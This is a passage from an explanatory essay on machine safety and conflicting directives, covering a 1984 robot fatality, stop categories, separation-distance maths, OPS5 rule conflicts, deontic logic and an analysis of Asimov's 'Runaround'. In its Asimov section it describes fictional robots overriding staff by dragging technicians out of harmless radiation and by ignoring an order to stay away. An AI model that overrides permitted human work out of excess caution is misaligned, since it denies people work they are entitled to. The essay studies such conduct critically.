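An American accident in July 1984 involved a stalled Unimate. The robot took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a tank and put them into a trimming press, in 27 steps that lasted about a minute. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health describes a safety rail around the robot with an interlocked gate. There were gaps of 32 inches between the gate and the die-casting machine and 19 inches at the other end of the rail. An experienced operator got past the rail, perhaps to clear scrap metal with an air hose, and the rear of the robot pinned him against a steel post. A colleague found him after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes.

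The robot had stalled against his chest and was still pressing because its programmed movement was incomplete. He died five days later. As in the earlier example, where the boom jammed against a casting, no second rule opposed the robot's instruction.

### When stopping does harm

A stop protects people only if the machine is safe when still. That depends largely on what happens to the power, and IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop.

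| Category | What happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the machine coasts or brakes to rest | The jolt can throw a load, and the drives cannot steer the arm while it stops |
| 1 | The drives slow the machine under control, then the power goes off | The controlled slowing depends on working drives |
| 2 | The drives slow the machine under control and the power stays on | A fault or a stray signal can start it again |

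Kawaguchi and colleagues warn that a sudden stop can throw workpieces out of a robot's hand, and that oil on the surface makes this more likely with vacuum and magnetic pads. A vacuum pad may also let go when its pump loses power, so cutting all power could drop a car door on the person the stop was meant to protect. One remedy is a gripper that is held shut by a spring and needs power to open. The arm can also sink. Proctor and Tanguy's manual includes instructions for using hand control to bring the Unimate 2000 back if it has sagged below its joint limits while idle.

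If the arm has already trapped someone, stopping it may keep them trapped, because the brakes that hold the arm up also stop people from pushing it away. In the 1984 accident, the man's colleagues tried to back the robot off with a teach pendant, the hand-held control for programming it, but failed. The director of manufacturing freed him with a second pendant from another robot. The post that pinned him had been installed as a safety measure to limit erratic movements of the arm. Sanderson and colleagues suggest a routine that reverses the robot's motion when it meets an obstruction, and mention that one American manufacturer had built such a system. According to Fujimori's summary, Japanese guidance on sharing space with robots includes checking whether there is a gap of at least 500 millimetres between the arm and nearby structures, and whether human strength alone can free a trapped person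 when the drive power is off.

A hot part in a press causes a slower problem. If somebody opens the gate just after the robot has put a glowing billet between the dies, the robot stops before it can take the billet out. The billet keeps heating the dies as it cools and may be too cold to form when work resumes, so someone might have to reach in with tongs to remove it. A better design could keep the gate locked until the robot finishes unloading, if the person can safely wait. An emergency stop must still be available at all times, because the person may already be inside.

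A stationary vehicle can itself be a hazard on a public road. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stalled at junctions with dark traffic lights and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. There were so many requests at once that the replies were delayed. In 2026 several Waymo cars made the opposite mistake and drove into a construction closure on a freeway, where one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A stronger tendency to stop might have helped at the closure, but it would have worsened the congestion during the power cut.

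### Why people go around the guards

Stops reduce production, and people often had to go in and fix early robots. Kawaguchi and colleagues cite a 1981 survey by the magazine *Nikkei Mechanical*, in which 28.7 per cent of the reported average times between failures were under 100 hours and 75.1 per cent were under 1,000. At 100 hours, a robot that runs sixteen hours a day fails about every six days, and a line of ten such robots has a failure roughly every ten hours of running. Some of these failures were stops triggered by the robot's own controller. One car maker's list of faults in spot-welding robots includes mid-cycle halts after the controller detected too much current or an obstruction. The figures do not separate false alarms from stops that prevented damage, but a worker called to the third halt of the day may well expect another false alarm.

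Kawaguchi and colleagues add that people are more reluctant to press the emergency stop on larger production lines. At Proctor and Tanguy's workstation, recovering from an emergency stop meant resetting the box and powering up the whole system. The same boxes had a "hold" function that paused one robot mid-movement until somebody pressed a reset button. This was much more convenient for testing a program, but it left the power on. In a 1984 alert, NIOSH told supervisors not to let anyone into a robot's operating area unless the robot was on hold, powered down or at reduced speed. Kawaguchi and colleagues seem more cautious about the hold, warning that a robot in that state can start unexpectedly.

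Workers can avoid the safety stop altogether by going around the guard. Sanderson and colleagues observe that employees sometimes climb over a fence rather than use its interlocked gate, and cite a study in which unauthorised entry was an important factor in 18 robot accidents in Japan. Sato also accounts for people who disable the interlock itself. Sanderson and colleagues also cite a Swedish series of 36 injuries, of which 15 happened during repair, programming or setting up, and 14 during normal operation. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that accidents in Japan still happened most often when people entered the working area for maintenance and inspection.

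A gate switch detects only whether the gate is open. When a worker climbs the fence or squeezes through a gap, the gate stays shut, current keeps flowing around the loop, and nothing in the circuit blocks the work command. NIOSH thought the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor in the 1984 death, since trainers and colleagues had warned him to stay out. That may be so, but a 32-inch opening beside a locked gate is also a design fault, and the company later closed the gaps with a new fence.

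### From fences to graded speed

Governments and industry bodies responded first by separating people from robots more thoroughly. Japan recorded six robot accidents in 1981, including Urada's death, and in 1983 it added robots to its safety regulations. Fujimori explains that employers had to provide a fence or equivalent protection where contact could injure someone, and had to stop the robot for repairs and cleaning unless the work required it to run. Robots with motors of up to 80 watts were exempt.

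The first American robot safety standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06, followed in 1986. Sanderson and colleagues quote a 1984 draft, which required protection to match the hazard and every robot capable of hazardous motion to have a slow speed. They point out that ropes and floor markings only warn people, and that a dangerous robot may need a six-foot fence with an interlocked gate. They add that nobody had yet determined by experiment what speed was slow enough to be safe.

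The International Organization for Standardization published its own robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 1992. It later split the standard into two parts, one for the robot (2006) and one for the complete installation (2011). In 2016 a supplement, ISO/TS 15066, gave detailed methods for people and robots to share a space, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed much of it. The new edition applies the word "collaborative" to an application rather than to a robot, because even an arm that moves gently is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

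Designers now have more ways to let a robot hand a part to a worker. The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association's *機能安全が可能にする機械の安全確保* describes three. In the simplest, the worker opens a gate and the robot stops. In another, the arm reaches out through a small opening and pauses there while the worker takes the part. The most advanced has no fence. Sensors track the person, and the robot slows down as they approach and then pauses. If a sensor fails, no barrier protects the person, so this arrangement needs safety controls that can detect their own faults. Robots were still involved in about 30 workplace accidents a year in Japan, according to the association's *機能安全活用実践マニュアル ロボットシステム編* (2018), though the number had been falling.

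How close a person may come depends on how far both parties can travel before the robot is still. In a simplified form of the ISO/TS 15066 calculation, the minimum separation is

*S* = *v*ₚ(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*ᵣ*t*₁ + *b* + *m*,

where *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*₁ the time the system takes to react, *t*₂ the time the robot takes to brake, *b* the distance it covers while braking, and *m* a margin for an outstretched arm and errors in measurement.

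Take a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds, covering 0.15 metres as it does so. The usual assumption for a walking person is 1.6 metres per second, and the margin in this example is 0.3 metres:

*S* = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 metres.

At 0.25 metres per second, with the same brakes, the robot stops in 0.075 seconds and travels about a centimetre as it does so. It then needs a separation of only 0.61 metres. A technician standing 0.8 metres away is too close for the robot to work at full speed, but it can keep working at a quarter of that speed. To make this change safely, the controller has to start slowing the robot before the technician comes within 1.19 metres.

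Slowing down is a third option in the sense defined earlier. It satisfies the constraint because the robot can still stop in time, and it satisfies the work order unless the order sets a deadline that the slower speed would miss. If the technician steps closer than the slow speed allows, the robot has to stop, as it would behind an open gate.

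## Conflicting rules in expert systems and formal logic

In fiction, a robot freezes when two of its rules conflict. In an expert system, two rules often apply at once, and the program has a routine for choosing between them. If that routine fails, the machine may freeze, but the worst outcome is that it acts anyway.

### How a rule-based program runs

OPS5 is a programming language from Carnegie Mellon University, and XCON, the program that chose components for Digital's computers, ran in it. Forgy (1981), in *OPS5 User's Manual*, describes two stores. Working memory holds facts about the current situation, such as that block 1 is red and weighs 500 grams. Production memory holds the if-then rules, each with a list of conditions and a list of actions. The interpreter, the program that applies the rules, repeats a short cycle:

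1. Match: find every rule whose conditions fit the current facts.
2. Choose: select one of these rules, or stop if there are none.
3. Act: carry out the rule's actions, which usually add, change or remove facts.
4. Go back to step 1.

A rule changes the facts rather than naming the next rule, and the changed facts determine which rules match in the next cycle.

Forgy calls the set of matching rules the "conflict set" and the choice among them "conflict resolution". These names are misleading, because the rules in a conflict set may be compatible. If one rule switches on a lamp and another prints a label, both belong to the conflict set whenever they match, even though a machine could do both.

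A decision tree, by contrast, sorts cases through a series of questions, like a flow chart for diagnosing a car that won't start. For a welding arm, the first question might be whether a part is ready. If it is, the second is whether a person is near. The arm holds still if someone is near and welds if not. Each case follows one branch to one answer, so answers never conflict. The arm gets stuck only if it cannot answer a question, perhaps because a sensor has failed, or if the tree's author left out a branch.

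The disadvantage of a tree is that a new consideration, such as whether the torch is hot, may need a new question on several branches. In a rule-based system, the programmer can often just add a rule. Forgy says that OPS5's way of choosing among rules makes this easy, because new rules tend to fire at the right time.

### Weld or hold

Suppose a programmer gives an arm two rules:

- **Weld:** if a part is ready, weld it.
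- **Hold:** if a part is ready and a person is near, hold still.

When a part is ready and a person is near, both rules match, and the arm cannot obey both. OPS5's basic strategy, called LEX, applies four tests in order:

1. Discard any rule that has already fired on the same facts.
2. Prefer the rule that matches more recent facts.
3. If the rules tie on recency, prefer the more specific one, meaning the one with more conditions to test.
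4. If they still tie, choose arbitrarily.

OPS5 measures recency by giving each fact a number called a time tag, which is higher for facts created or changed more recently. If the part arrives first and the person second, the part has tag 1 and the person has tag 2. The weld rule matches only the part, while the hold rule matches both the part and the person. OPS5 compares the highest tag for each rule and picks hold, because 2 is higher than 1.

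If the person was there first, the person has tag 1 and the part has tag 2. The part is then the most recent fact for both rules, so OPS5 compares their second facts. Weld has no second fact, and OPS5 favors the rule with facts left over, so it picks hold again.

The third test matters when both rules match exactly the same facts. For example, the programmer could store the state of the whole work area as one fact, with an entry for the part and another for the person. The rules would then tie on recency, and OPS5 would pick hold because hold tests two entries instead of one. Forgy reasoned that a more specific rule applies in fewer cases, so it is more likely to be appropriate when it applies.

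So far, OPS5 has selected the safe rule every time. On the next cycle, however, it discards hold, because hold has already fired on these facts. If hold only sent a stop signal and left the facts unchanged, weld still matches, and no other rule competes with it. The arm starts welding beside the person a fraction of a second after the order to hold. The first test is useful because it prevents a rule from firing on the same data forever, as could happen in early systems of this kind, but here it disables the rule about harm after a single use.

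To prevent this, hold could change the facts, for example by changing the part's status from "ready" to "held" so that weld no longer matches. Alternatively, the programmer could add a condition to weld requiring that no person is near, which OPS5 allows. The two rules would then never match at the same time, much like two branches of a decision tree.

Recency is also an unreliable guide to importance. Suppose the programmer changes the original weld rule to also require that the torch is hot. The part arrives (tag 1), a person walks up (tag 2), and then the torch reaches its working temperature (tag 3). Weld matches facts 3 and 1, and hold matches facts 2 and 1. OPS5 picks weld only because the torch warmed up after the person arrived.

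OPS5 has a second strategy, MEA, which begins by comparing the facts that match each rule's first condition. This helps the program stay on its current task, but it makes the order of the conditions matter. In the original two rules, for example, hold can be written in two logically equivalent ways. If the person was there before the part, OPS5 picks hold when the rule is written "if a part is ready and a person is near". It picks weld when hold is written "if a person is near and a part is ready", because hold's first condition then matches the older fact.

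In all these cases, OPS5 selects a rule and continues running. But none of its tests measures how bad it would be to ignore a rule, so a programmer who wants the rule about harm to take priority has to build that in.

### Missing rules and endless loops

If no rule matches, the OPS5 interpreter halts and returns control to the user. This can happen even after a programmer has repaired the hold rule. Suppose hold marks the part as "held", and a third rule marks it as "ready" again when no person is near. While the person is still near, none of the three rules matches, so the interpreter halts. The arm stays still even after the person leaves, because the interpreter is no longer running and nothing updates the facts.

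The arm stopped because weld and hold clashed, and it failed to restart because the program lacked a rule for waiting. Such a rule could read the sensor again and replace the old reading, so that the rule had a new fact to match on the next cycle. Soar, a later rule-based system, treats the lack of a suitable choice as a new problem to solve.

Rules can also add contradictory facts. One rule might add the fact that the arm should move, and another that it should stay. OPS5 stores both, because the interpreter only looks for matches and does not check whether the facts contradict each other. A rule that matches "move" will then fire even though "stay" is also stored.

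The result is different if the two rules overwrite the same entry. Suppose one rule changes the arm's command from "stay" to "move" whenever a part is ready, and another changes it back whenever a person is near. Each change gives the command a new time tag, so the test against repetition does not stop them, and the rules take turns indefinitely. The arm might twitch, or not move at all if the commands alternate faster than it can respond.

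The conflict causes this dithering, since deleting either rule would end the loop. This is the closest an OPS5 program comes to the common account, although the program would still be running at full speed.

### What follows from a contradiction

The fictional robot that says "does not compute" seems to have reached a point where logic gives it no answer. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a contradiction has the opposite effect: every statement follows from it. Let *p* be "the gate is open" and *q* any other statement, such as "the arm should swing left". The proof takes four lines:

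1. *p* (premise)
2. not-*p* (premise)
3. *p* or *q* (from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if one of its parts is)
4. *q* (from lines 2 and 3, because if *p* is false, the other part must be true)

The proof also works if *q* is "the arm should swing right" or "the arm should open its gripper". A program that used classical logic to deduce commands, and obeyed every command it could prove, could therefore prove all of them. It might obey the first one it found, or keep finding new ones. It could stop only if its programmer had programmed it to stop when it found a contradiction.

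The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), revised in 2026, credits this argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician. Nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted its conclusion, and it became standard only when logic became mathematical in the late nineteenth century. In the late fifteenth century, logicians in Cologne rejected the inference in line 4, which uses not-*p* to rule out *p* even though *p* is true according to line 1.

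A *paraconsistent* logic is one in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Such a logic is useful partly because large databases often contain contradictions, due to typing errors or data from several sources, and there is no general procedure for finding them all. If one sensor reports that a gate is open and another that it is shut, a program using a paraconsistent logic could still reason sensibly about the conveyor.

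OPS5 avoids the problem more crudely. It draws only the conclusions its rules spell out and has no built-in step from "*p*" to "*p* or *q*". Some costlier software of the 1980s could keep contradictory assumptions apart. *Experiences with a knowledge engineering toolkit*, by Robinson, Hardy and colleagues, describes ART, which let a user pursue incompatible lines of reasoning side by side in separate contexts.

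### Conflicting obligations

Many of a robot's directives are commands rather than statements of fact. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, deals with commands more directly. In this logic, O*p* means "it ought to be the case that *p*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains the standard system in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. O*p* is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world, and the system assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world.

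This assumption rules out conflicting obligations. Suppose that *p* ought to be the case and that not-*p* ought to be the case too. Take any acceptable world. Because of the first obligation, *p* is true there, and because of the second, not-*p* is true there, which is impossible. The standard system therefore includes the principle

¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*),

or in words, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

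This principle does not allow an arm to be ordered both to weld and to hold still, even though neither order is the negation of the other. Holding still implies not welding, and in the standard system an obligation extends to whatever it implies. The arm ought not to weld, then, which contradicts the order to weld. The system therefore rules out conflicts as defined earlier, where the overlap between the directives is empty, and using it to describe an arm with conflicting directives produces a contradiction.

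The assumption that obligations never conflict is reasonable if "ought" means what is best all things considered, but much less so for a set of rules from a production manager, a safety officer and a machine's manufacturer. The survey chapter *Deontic Logic* describes the first systems as unsuitable for analysing how people reason with norms, because they exclude conflicts.

The standard system can also turn sensible instructions into a contradiction. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a puzzle about a man who ought to help his neighbours. It works just as well with a robot arm:

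1. The arm ought to stay out of the shared area.
2. It ought to be that if the arm stays out, its warning lamp is off.
3. If the arm does not stay out, its lamp ought not to be off.
4. The arm does not stay out.

A factory could easily have these instructions and an arm that has broken the first of them. But in the most direct translation into the standard system, lines 1 and 2 imply that the lamp ought to be off, and lines 3 and 4 imply that it ought not to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same contradiction from a promise to help a friend and a duty to apologise for breaking it. According to the Stanford entry, almost everyone now agrees that the standard system cannot properly express instructions like the third, which apply once something has gone wrong. A formal contradiction may therefore come from the notation rather than the instructions.

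Dropping the principle that forbids conflicting obligations is not enough to allow them, because an arbitrary obligation can still follow from a conflict. Van der Torre and Tan show this in an analysis of a paradox named after the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose a robot arm ought to weld and ought not to weld. Because it ought to weld, it ought to weld or open its gripper. Together with the obligation not to weld, this implies that it ought to open its gripper without welding, and therefore that it ought to open its gripper. The same steps would prove an obligation to do anything else.

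Van der Torre and Tan solve this by fixing the order of the steps. A reasoner may combine compatible obligations and then weaken the result, for instance from "weld" to "weld or open the gripper", but it may not combine a weakened obligation with others. This blocks the proof, which weakens an obligation before combining it. The arm still has conflicting obligations about welding, but they no longer imply anything about the gripper.

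Another approach is defeasible logic, in which a rule supports its conclusion only if no opposing rule defeats it. Governatori and Mullins use this approach to study legal norms as if-then rules in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*. If the rule to hold outranks the rule to weld, the arm must hold still. If neither outranks the other, a cautious version of the logic draws neither conclusion.

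An arm that moves only when it can prove a command to move would then stand still, so conflicting rules can cause the freeze described in the common account. With the same rules and logic, an arm that does its normal work unless it can prove that something forbids it would weld. Governatori and Mullins ask whether a logic should allow permissions to follow from conflicting norms. The answer could determine whether a robot that needs permission to move does so.

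A logic specifies only what follows from a set of premises. Whether a robot stalls depends on the program that applies the rules, including how it chooses among them and what it does when it reaches no conclusion.

### The robot in the porch

Engineers can now look for such conflicts before a robot runs. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) uses a toolkit that translates instructions from simple, structured English into a logic with terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually". The toolkit then tries to construct a controller that follows every instruction whatever happens around the robot, as long as the user's stated assumptions hold. If no such controller exists, the toolkit does not produce one.

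Some instructions are impossible to follow in any circumstances, such as to start in the kitchen and always avoid the kitchen. Others become impossible only because of events the robot doesn't control. A robot told to follow a person and avoid the kitchen can do both until the person goes into the kitchen.

A more complicated example concerns a robot that patrols a house with these instructions among others:

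- If it senses a person, it must radio for help and stay where it is.
- If it finds a hazardous item, it must pick it up, take it to the porch and drop it there.
- It must not be in the porch unless it is carrying an item.

Each instruction makes sense on its own, but they conflict when the robot reaches the porch with an item and senses a person there. It has to drop the item, and once empty-handed it has to leave, but it also has to stay because of the person. Picking up another item would help, but the user has specified that no hazardous items appear in the porch, so the robot has no permitted next move. Raman and Kress-Gazit call this a deadlock, though it is a conflict of directives in the sense used here, since no two parts are waiting for each other.

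The tool finds the responsible sentences in four steps:

1. It works out how events could defeat the robot. In this case, a person appears while the robot is in the porch.
2. It describes the resulting situation in a logical formula, which covers the robot's current state, its next sensor readings and everything the instructions require of its next move.
3. It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true. There is none, so the solver returns a small part of the formula that is already contradictory.
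4. It traces this part back to the original English sentences and highlights them.

The contradictory instructions require the robot both to be in the porch at the next step and not to be there. The tool leaves out instructions about patrolling other rooms because they play no role in the contradiction. Removing any one of the highlighted sentences would make a controller possible. An earlier version of the tool highlighted every restriction on the robot's behaviour and every sentence about its starting state, which helped the user much less.

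The solver checks all the sentences together, so it can also find conflicts that checking them in pairs would miss, such as the one between the work order, the person and the open clamp. Most of the solver's runs in Raman and Kress-Gazit's examples took less than a millisecond.

It is harder to explain why a robot can keep moving but never reach its goal. In one example, a robot has to get to the far end of a building but must stay out of a room on the way whenever it senses a person. If it always senses a person, it can wander around the first four rooms forever without breaking a rule. The tool has to look at least nine steps ahead to find the reason. In fewer steps, the robot could not reach the goal even without the restriction, so the solver identifies the layout of the building as the cause.

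Raman and Kress-Gazit have a slower method for cases where looking ahead does not give a useful answer. Their tool removes one restriction at a time and checks whether a controller has become possible. If so, the restriction is part of the problem, and the tool puts it back. Otherwise the tool leaves it out. The restrictions that remain are together enough to cause the failure, and each one is necessary for it.

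The toolkit rejects the porch instructions even if people rarely go there, because a single visit could leave the robot with no permitted move. The user can relax one of the rules or add the assumption that nobody will be in the porch. With that assumption, the robot gets a controller, but the guarantee no longer holds if someone does enter the porch.

### Expert systems and robots in the 1980s

Most robots in the 1980s did not run on expert systems. Robinson and colleagues, a robotics group at Aberystwyth in Wales, report that the commercial languages for programming them were procedural, meaning that the programmer wrote out each action in order. Unimation's VAL was one such language. The programs specified what the arm should do but not why, so if an action failed, the controller could at most repeat it unchanged.

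At least one working factory was an exception. In 1981, Carnegie Mellon and the manufacturer Westinghouse began a project to automate the forging of turbine blades, which involved metal at 1,200 degrees Celsius, a furnace, a forge and long-armed robots. Bourne's 1986 article *CML* describes the rule-based language that coordinated the machines. The first system to use it was in production for several months in the autumn of 1984, and the installation eventually had nine machines.

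The language, CML, sat above the machines' own controllers. It kept a table of what each machine was doing, compared the table with its rules, and sent commands, such as one to load the furnace. The robot's controller then carried out the movements. CML's rules included interlocks. A robot could not reach into the furnace until the door was open, and the door had to close when the robot left so that the heat would not melt hydraulic hoses. These rules protected equipment. To protect people, the project kept them out of the area.

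When no rule matched, the system Bourne describes let a person point to the right action on a screen. It then made a new rule to take that action whenever all the machines were in the same states, and work resumed. With nine machines and one type of part, the system had learned the key rules this way after about four production cycles.

Since each new rule listed the state of every machine, two rules for different situations could not match at once. This produced many rules, which Bourne's group tried to merge. For example, if the robot can only be working or waiting, and there is a rule to start measuring a part in each case, a single rule that omits the robot's state can replace both. The group also experimented with bolder generalisations. If the robot could also be idle, a program might infer from the same two rules that measuring was safe then too. Bourne considered this too risky where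 machines could damage each other. An incorrect generalisation would probably have made a machine act when it should have waited, rather than freeze.

Robinson and colleagues' system, AFFIRM, supervised a robot assembly area in the laboratory. It broke a job such as assembling a gearbox into smaller and smaller tasks, with conditions that determined what to do if a task failed. If no condition covered the failure, the system halted and kept a record of what it had been doing so that someone could find the cause.

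The group wrote AFFIRM in a procedural language in 1983 and 1984, then rebuilt it in ART with if-then rules. They now had to make the rules fire in the right order, a problem the first version did not have. They concluded that a procedural language was good enough for a fixed sequence of actions, and that rules would be more useful for diagnosing errors.

Another research robot, at the National Bureau of Standards, used something closer to a decision tree. *The Real-Time Control System of the Horizontal Workstation Robot* (Wavering and Fiala, 1987) describes a large Cincinnati Milacron arm that loaded a machine tool. Every 40 milliseconds, its control programs read their inputs, used them to select a row in a table, and carried out the action in that row. The programmers kept the tables small so that people could read and check them. Because the programs selected one row at a time, the controller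 did not have to choose among competing rules.

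## Strict ranking and balanced strengths in Asimov's Three Laws

The controllers described so far rarely had to weigh a work instruction against a rule about harm, because most followed one instruction at a time. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws apply to everything his fictional robots do, and their wording ranks protecting people from harm first, obeying orders second, and self-protection third. An order should therefore always override self-protection. But in "Runaround", the first story to state all three laws, the robot gets stuck because its laws do not strictly follow this ranking.

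### Speedy at the selenium pool

In Asimov's *Runaround*, two engineers, Powell and Donovan, go to Mercury to reopen a mine. The equipment that shields their station from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away, treating it as a routine errand and not mentioning any urgency. Five hours later Speedy has not come back. Donovan has tracked its position for the last two hours, and it has circled the pool four times. When the men get close enough to call to it, it recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away.

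Powell works out that each law acts on the robot with a certain strength, which he calls a potential. The order is weak because Donovan gave it casually. The Third Law is unusually strong because Speedy is an expensive new model whose makers wanted it to avoid danger. Powell guesses that volcanic gas is seeping out near the pool and that it contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron. As Speedy approaches, the danger increases and strengthens the Third Law until it balances the order. Speedy stays at that distance, and the strain on its brain makes it act drunk.

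The men can't strengthen the order, because Speedy thinks they are playing a game. Donovan suggests increasing the danger instead. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when heated, so they have two older robots throw jars of the acid behind Speedy. Speedy runs away from the gas and towards the men, but goes back to its circle as the gas drifts off. Powell realises that they have only moved the point of balance and need to get "outside both rules".

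Powell walks so far into the sunlight that he cannot get back alone, and calls for help. One of the older robots sets off to rescue him, though its makers designed it not to move without a rider and Powell orders it to stay away. Speedy reaches him first and carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool, with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and it returns in 42 minutes.

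In this story, Speedy's work order conflicts with a rule that protects the robot, and the rule against harm to people ends the stall. Speedy runs for hours, so its stall is closer to dithering than to a halt, and the common account of robots that froze does not fit very well. Retellings can easily change such details. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) write in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that the man approaches the same source of danger as the robot, but in the story the robot is avoiding the gas, while the sun threatens Powell.

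### A model of the circle

Asimov gives no formula for the potentials, so the numbers here are made up to illustrate Powell's explanation. Let *r* be the robot's distance from the pool. The order pulls the robot towards the pool with a strength of 1 at any distance. The danger pushes it away with a strength of 10/(1 + *r*²), which is 10 at the pool and falls with distance. The two balance when

1 = 10/(1 + *r*²),

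which gives *r*² = 9 and *r* = 3.

At a distance of 4, the push is about 0.6, so the order is stronger and the robot moves in. At a distance of 2, the push is 2, so the robot moves out. It therefore returns to a distance of 3 from either side.

| Situation | Strength of order | Danger at the pool | Robot settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual order | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Casual order, danger doubled | 1 | 20 | about 4.4 |
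| Firmer order | 4 | 10 | about 1.2 |
| Order stronger than the danger | above 10 | 10 | the pool itself |

The second row corresponds to the oxalic acid. The robot backs off from 3 to 4.4, then returns to 3 when the extra gas has gone. The last row suggests that an urgent order at the start would have sent Speedy straight into the pool despite the gas. The story doesn't test this, because Donovan gives his urgent order for a different pool.

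The model explains why Speedy keeps its distance, but not why it runs around the circle instead of stopping somewhere on it. Engineers have steered real robots with similar sums of pulls and pushes, called potential fields, and such a robot may stand still where the pulls and pushes balance.

Clarke describes Speedy's problem as a case of Buridan's ass, the donkey that cannot choose between two bales of hay. But if the donkey steps towards one bale, that bale becomes closer and probably more tempting, so the donkey is likely to keep going. If Speedy steps towards the pool, the danger pushes it back. One of Clarke's remedies for a standstill, moving a short distance and reassessing, would therefore work for the donkey but not for Speedy. His other remedy, an arbitrary choice, could work if Speedy then stuck to it all the way to the pool or all the way home.

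### Strict ranking, step by step

A *strict ranking* is an ordering of rules in which a lower rule counts only among actions that do equally well on every higher rule. Applied to the Three Laws, it gives a short procedure:

1. List the available actions.
2. Keep those that cause or allow the least harm to people.
3. Of these, keep those that disobey orders the least.
4. Of these, keep those that damage the robot the least.
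5. Carry out any action that remains.

This procedure always returns an action if the list is finite and has at least one entry. A finite list of scores has a lowest score, and at least one action has that score, so step 2 cannot remove everything. The same is true of steps 3 and 4. If *A* is the original set of actions and *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the sets left after each law, then

*A* ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ *A*₃ ≠ ∅.

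The set has to be finite because an infinite one may have no best member. A robot that must get as close as possible to a fire without touching it can always get a little closer.

The procedure also depends on keeping the best actions rather than only the acceptable ones. The First Law, as worded, simply forbids harm. If every available action harms someone, a program that discards all forbidden actions has none left, while one that chooses the least harmful action can still act.

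*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes working software that ranks actions in this way. A simulator predicts the outcome of each of two or three possible tasks, and a program called a governor uses Asimov's laws to put the tasks in order. Engineers can verify that the governor ranks the "least worst" task first. The paper uses the laws as a test case and refers to their "obvious shortcomings".

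Here is the procedure applied to Speedy, again with made-up scores, where 0 is best:

| Course of action | Harm to people | Disobedience | Damage to robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the selenium | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Keep circling | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Return without it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Donovan did not tell Speedy that anyone's life depended on the selenium, so as far as the robot knew, none of its options would harm a person, and the First Law ruled none of them out. Under a strict ranking, the Second Law would then have required Speedy to fetch the selenium, and the Third Law could not have overridden it. Speedy would have gone into the gas instead of circling, however casual the order was.

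The alternative is a *weighted combination*, which gives each rule a strength and acts on the sum, so a strong lower rule can balance a weak higher one. Suppose each point of damage adds a penalty of 1 and disobedience adds 5. The total penalty is then 8 for fetching the selenium, 8 for circling and 5 for returning, so the robot should go home. If disobedience adds 10 instead, the totals are 8, 13 and 10, and the robot should fetch the selenium. Circling is never the best option with positive weights, because it disobeys the order as much as going home does and causes more damage.

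Speedy's stall therefore depends on both balanced strengths and the robot deciding one step at a time, comparing the pull of the order with the push of the danger at its current position. A robot that compared whole trips would see that stopping three-quarters of the way to the pool accomplishes nothing.

### When the best action is to do nothing

A robot can usually stand still, and a strict ranking of the laws may select that option. If a welding arm could hurt a person by moving and nobody will come to harm if it waits, the First Law requires it to wait.

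The problem with a strict ranking is that even a tiny difference in risk to people overrides any order. Suppose a household robot has a one-in-a-million chance of tripping somebody when it crosses the kitchen, and no chance if it stays in its corner. Under this ranking, the robot should stay in its corner however often its owner orders it to make tea, because no amount of obedience can make up for any extra risk to people.

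Ranking can also make a robot too active, because the First Law forbids inaction as well as injury. In *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) describes a base where technicians sometimes have to work in weak gamma radiation, which is harmless if they don't stay long. The robots keep dashing in to drag them out. When the staff argue that people can safely stay for half an hour, the robots reply that someone might forget to leave. The staff respond by ordering some robots whose First Law lacks the part about inaction. Clarke points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall.

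Adding a tolerance might have been safer. If the robots treated every risk below a small threshold as zero, the technicians' radiation exposure and the walk across the kitchen would both count as harmless, and the robots would follow orders under the Second Law. But the laws do not specify a threshold, so the designer would have to choose one.

The laws can also leave a tie. Suppose two swimmers are in equal danger and a robot can reach only one of them in time. If nobody has given an order and both rescues are equally risky for the robot, both rescues are still on the list after the third law is applied. This is why the procedure ends with "any action that remains". A program that expected exactly one action at that point might stop with an error while both swimmers drowned.

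### Why Asimov's laws have strengths

Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if they are far enough apart. If every score is a whole number from 0 to 10, a designer can multiply harm by 121, disobedience by 11 and damage by 1. The worst possible disobedience and damage then total 120, less than the 121 for a single point of harm. Speedy's makers strengthened the Third Law until it could match a weak order, which left too small a gap between the second and third weights.

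The First Law seems to strictly outrank the other two. Powell says that they cannot stand against it, and the old robot's behavior supports this, since it ignores his order to stay away. The robots in "Runaround" therefore have a mixed system, in which people's safety always comes first but orders and self-protection are balanced against each other.

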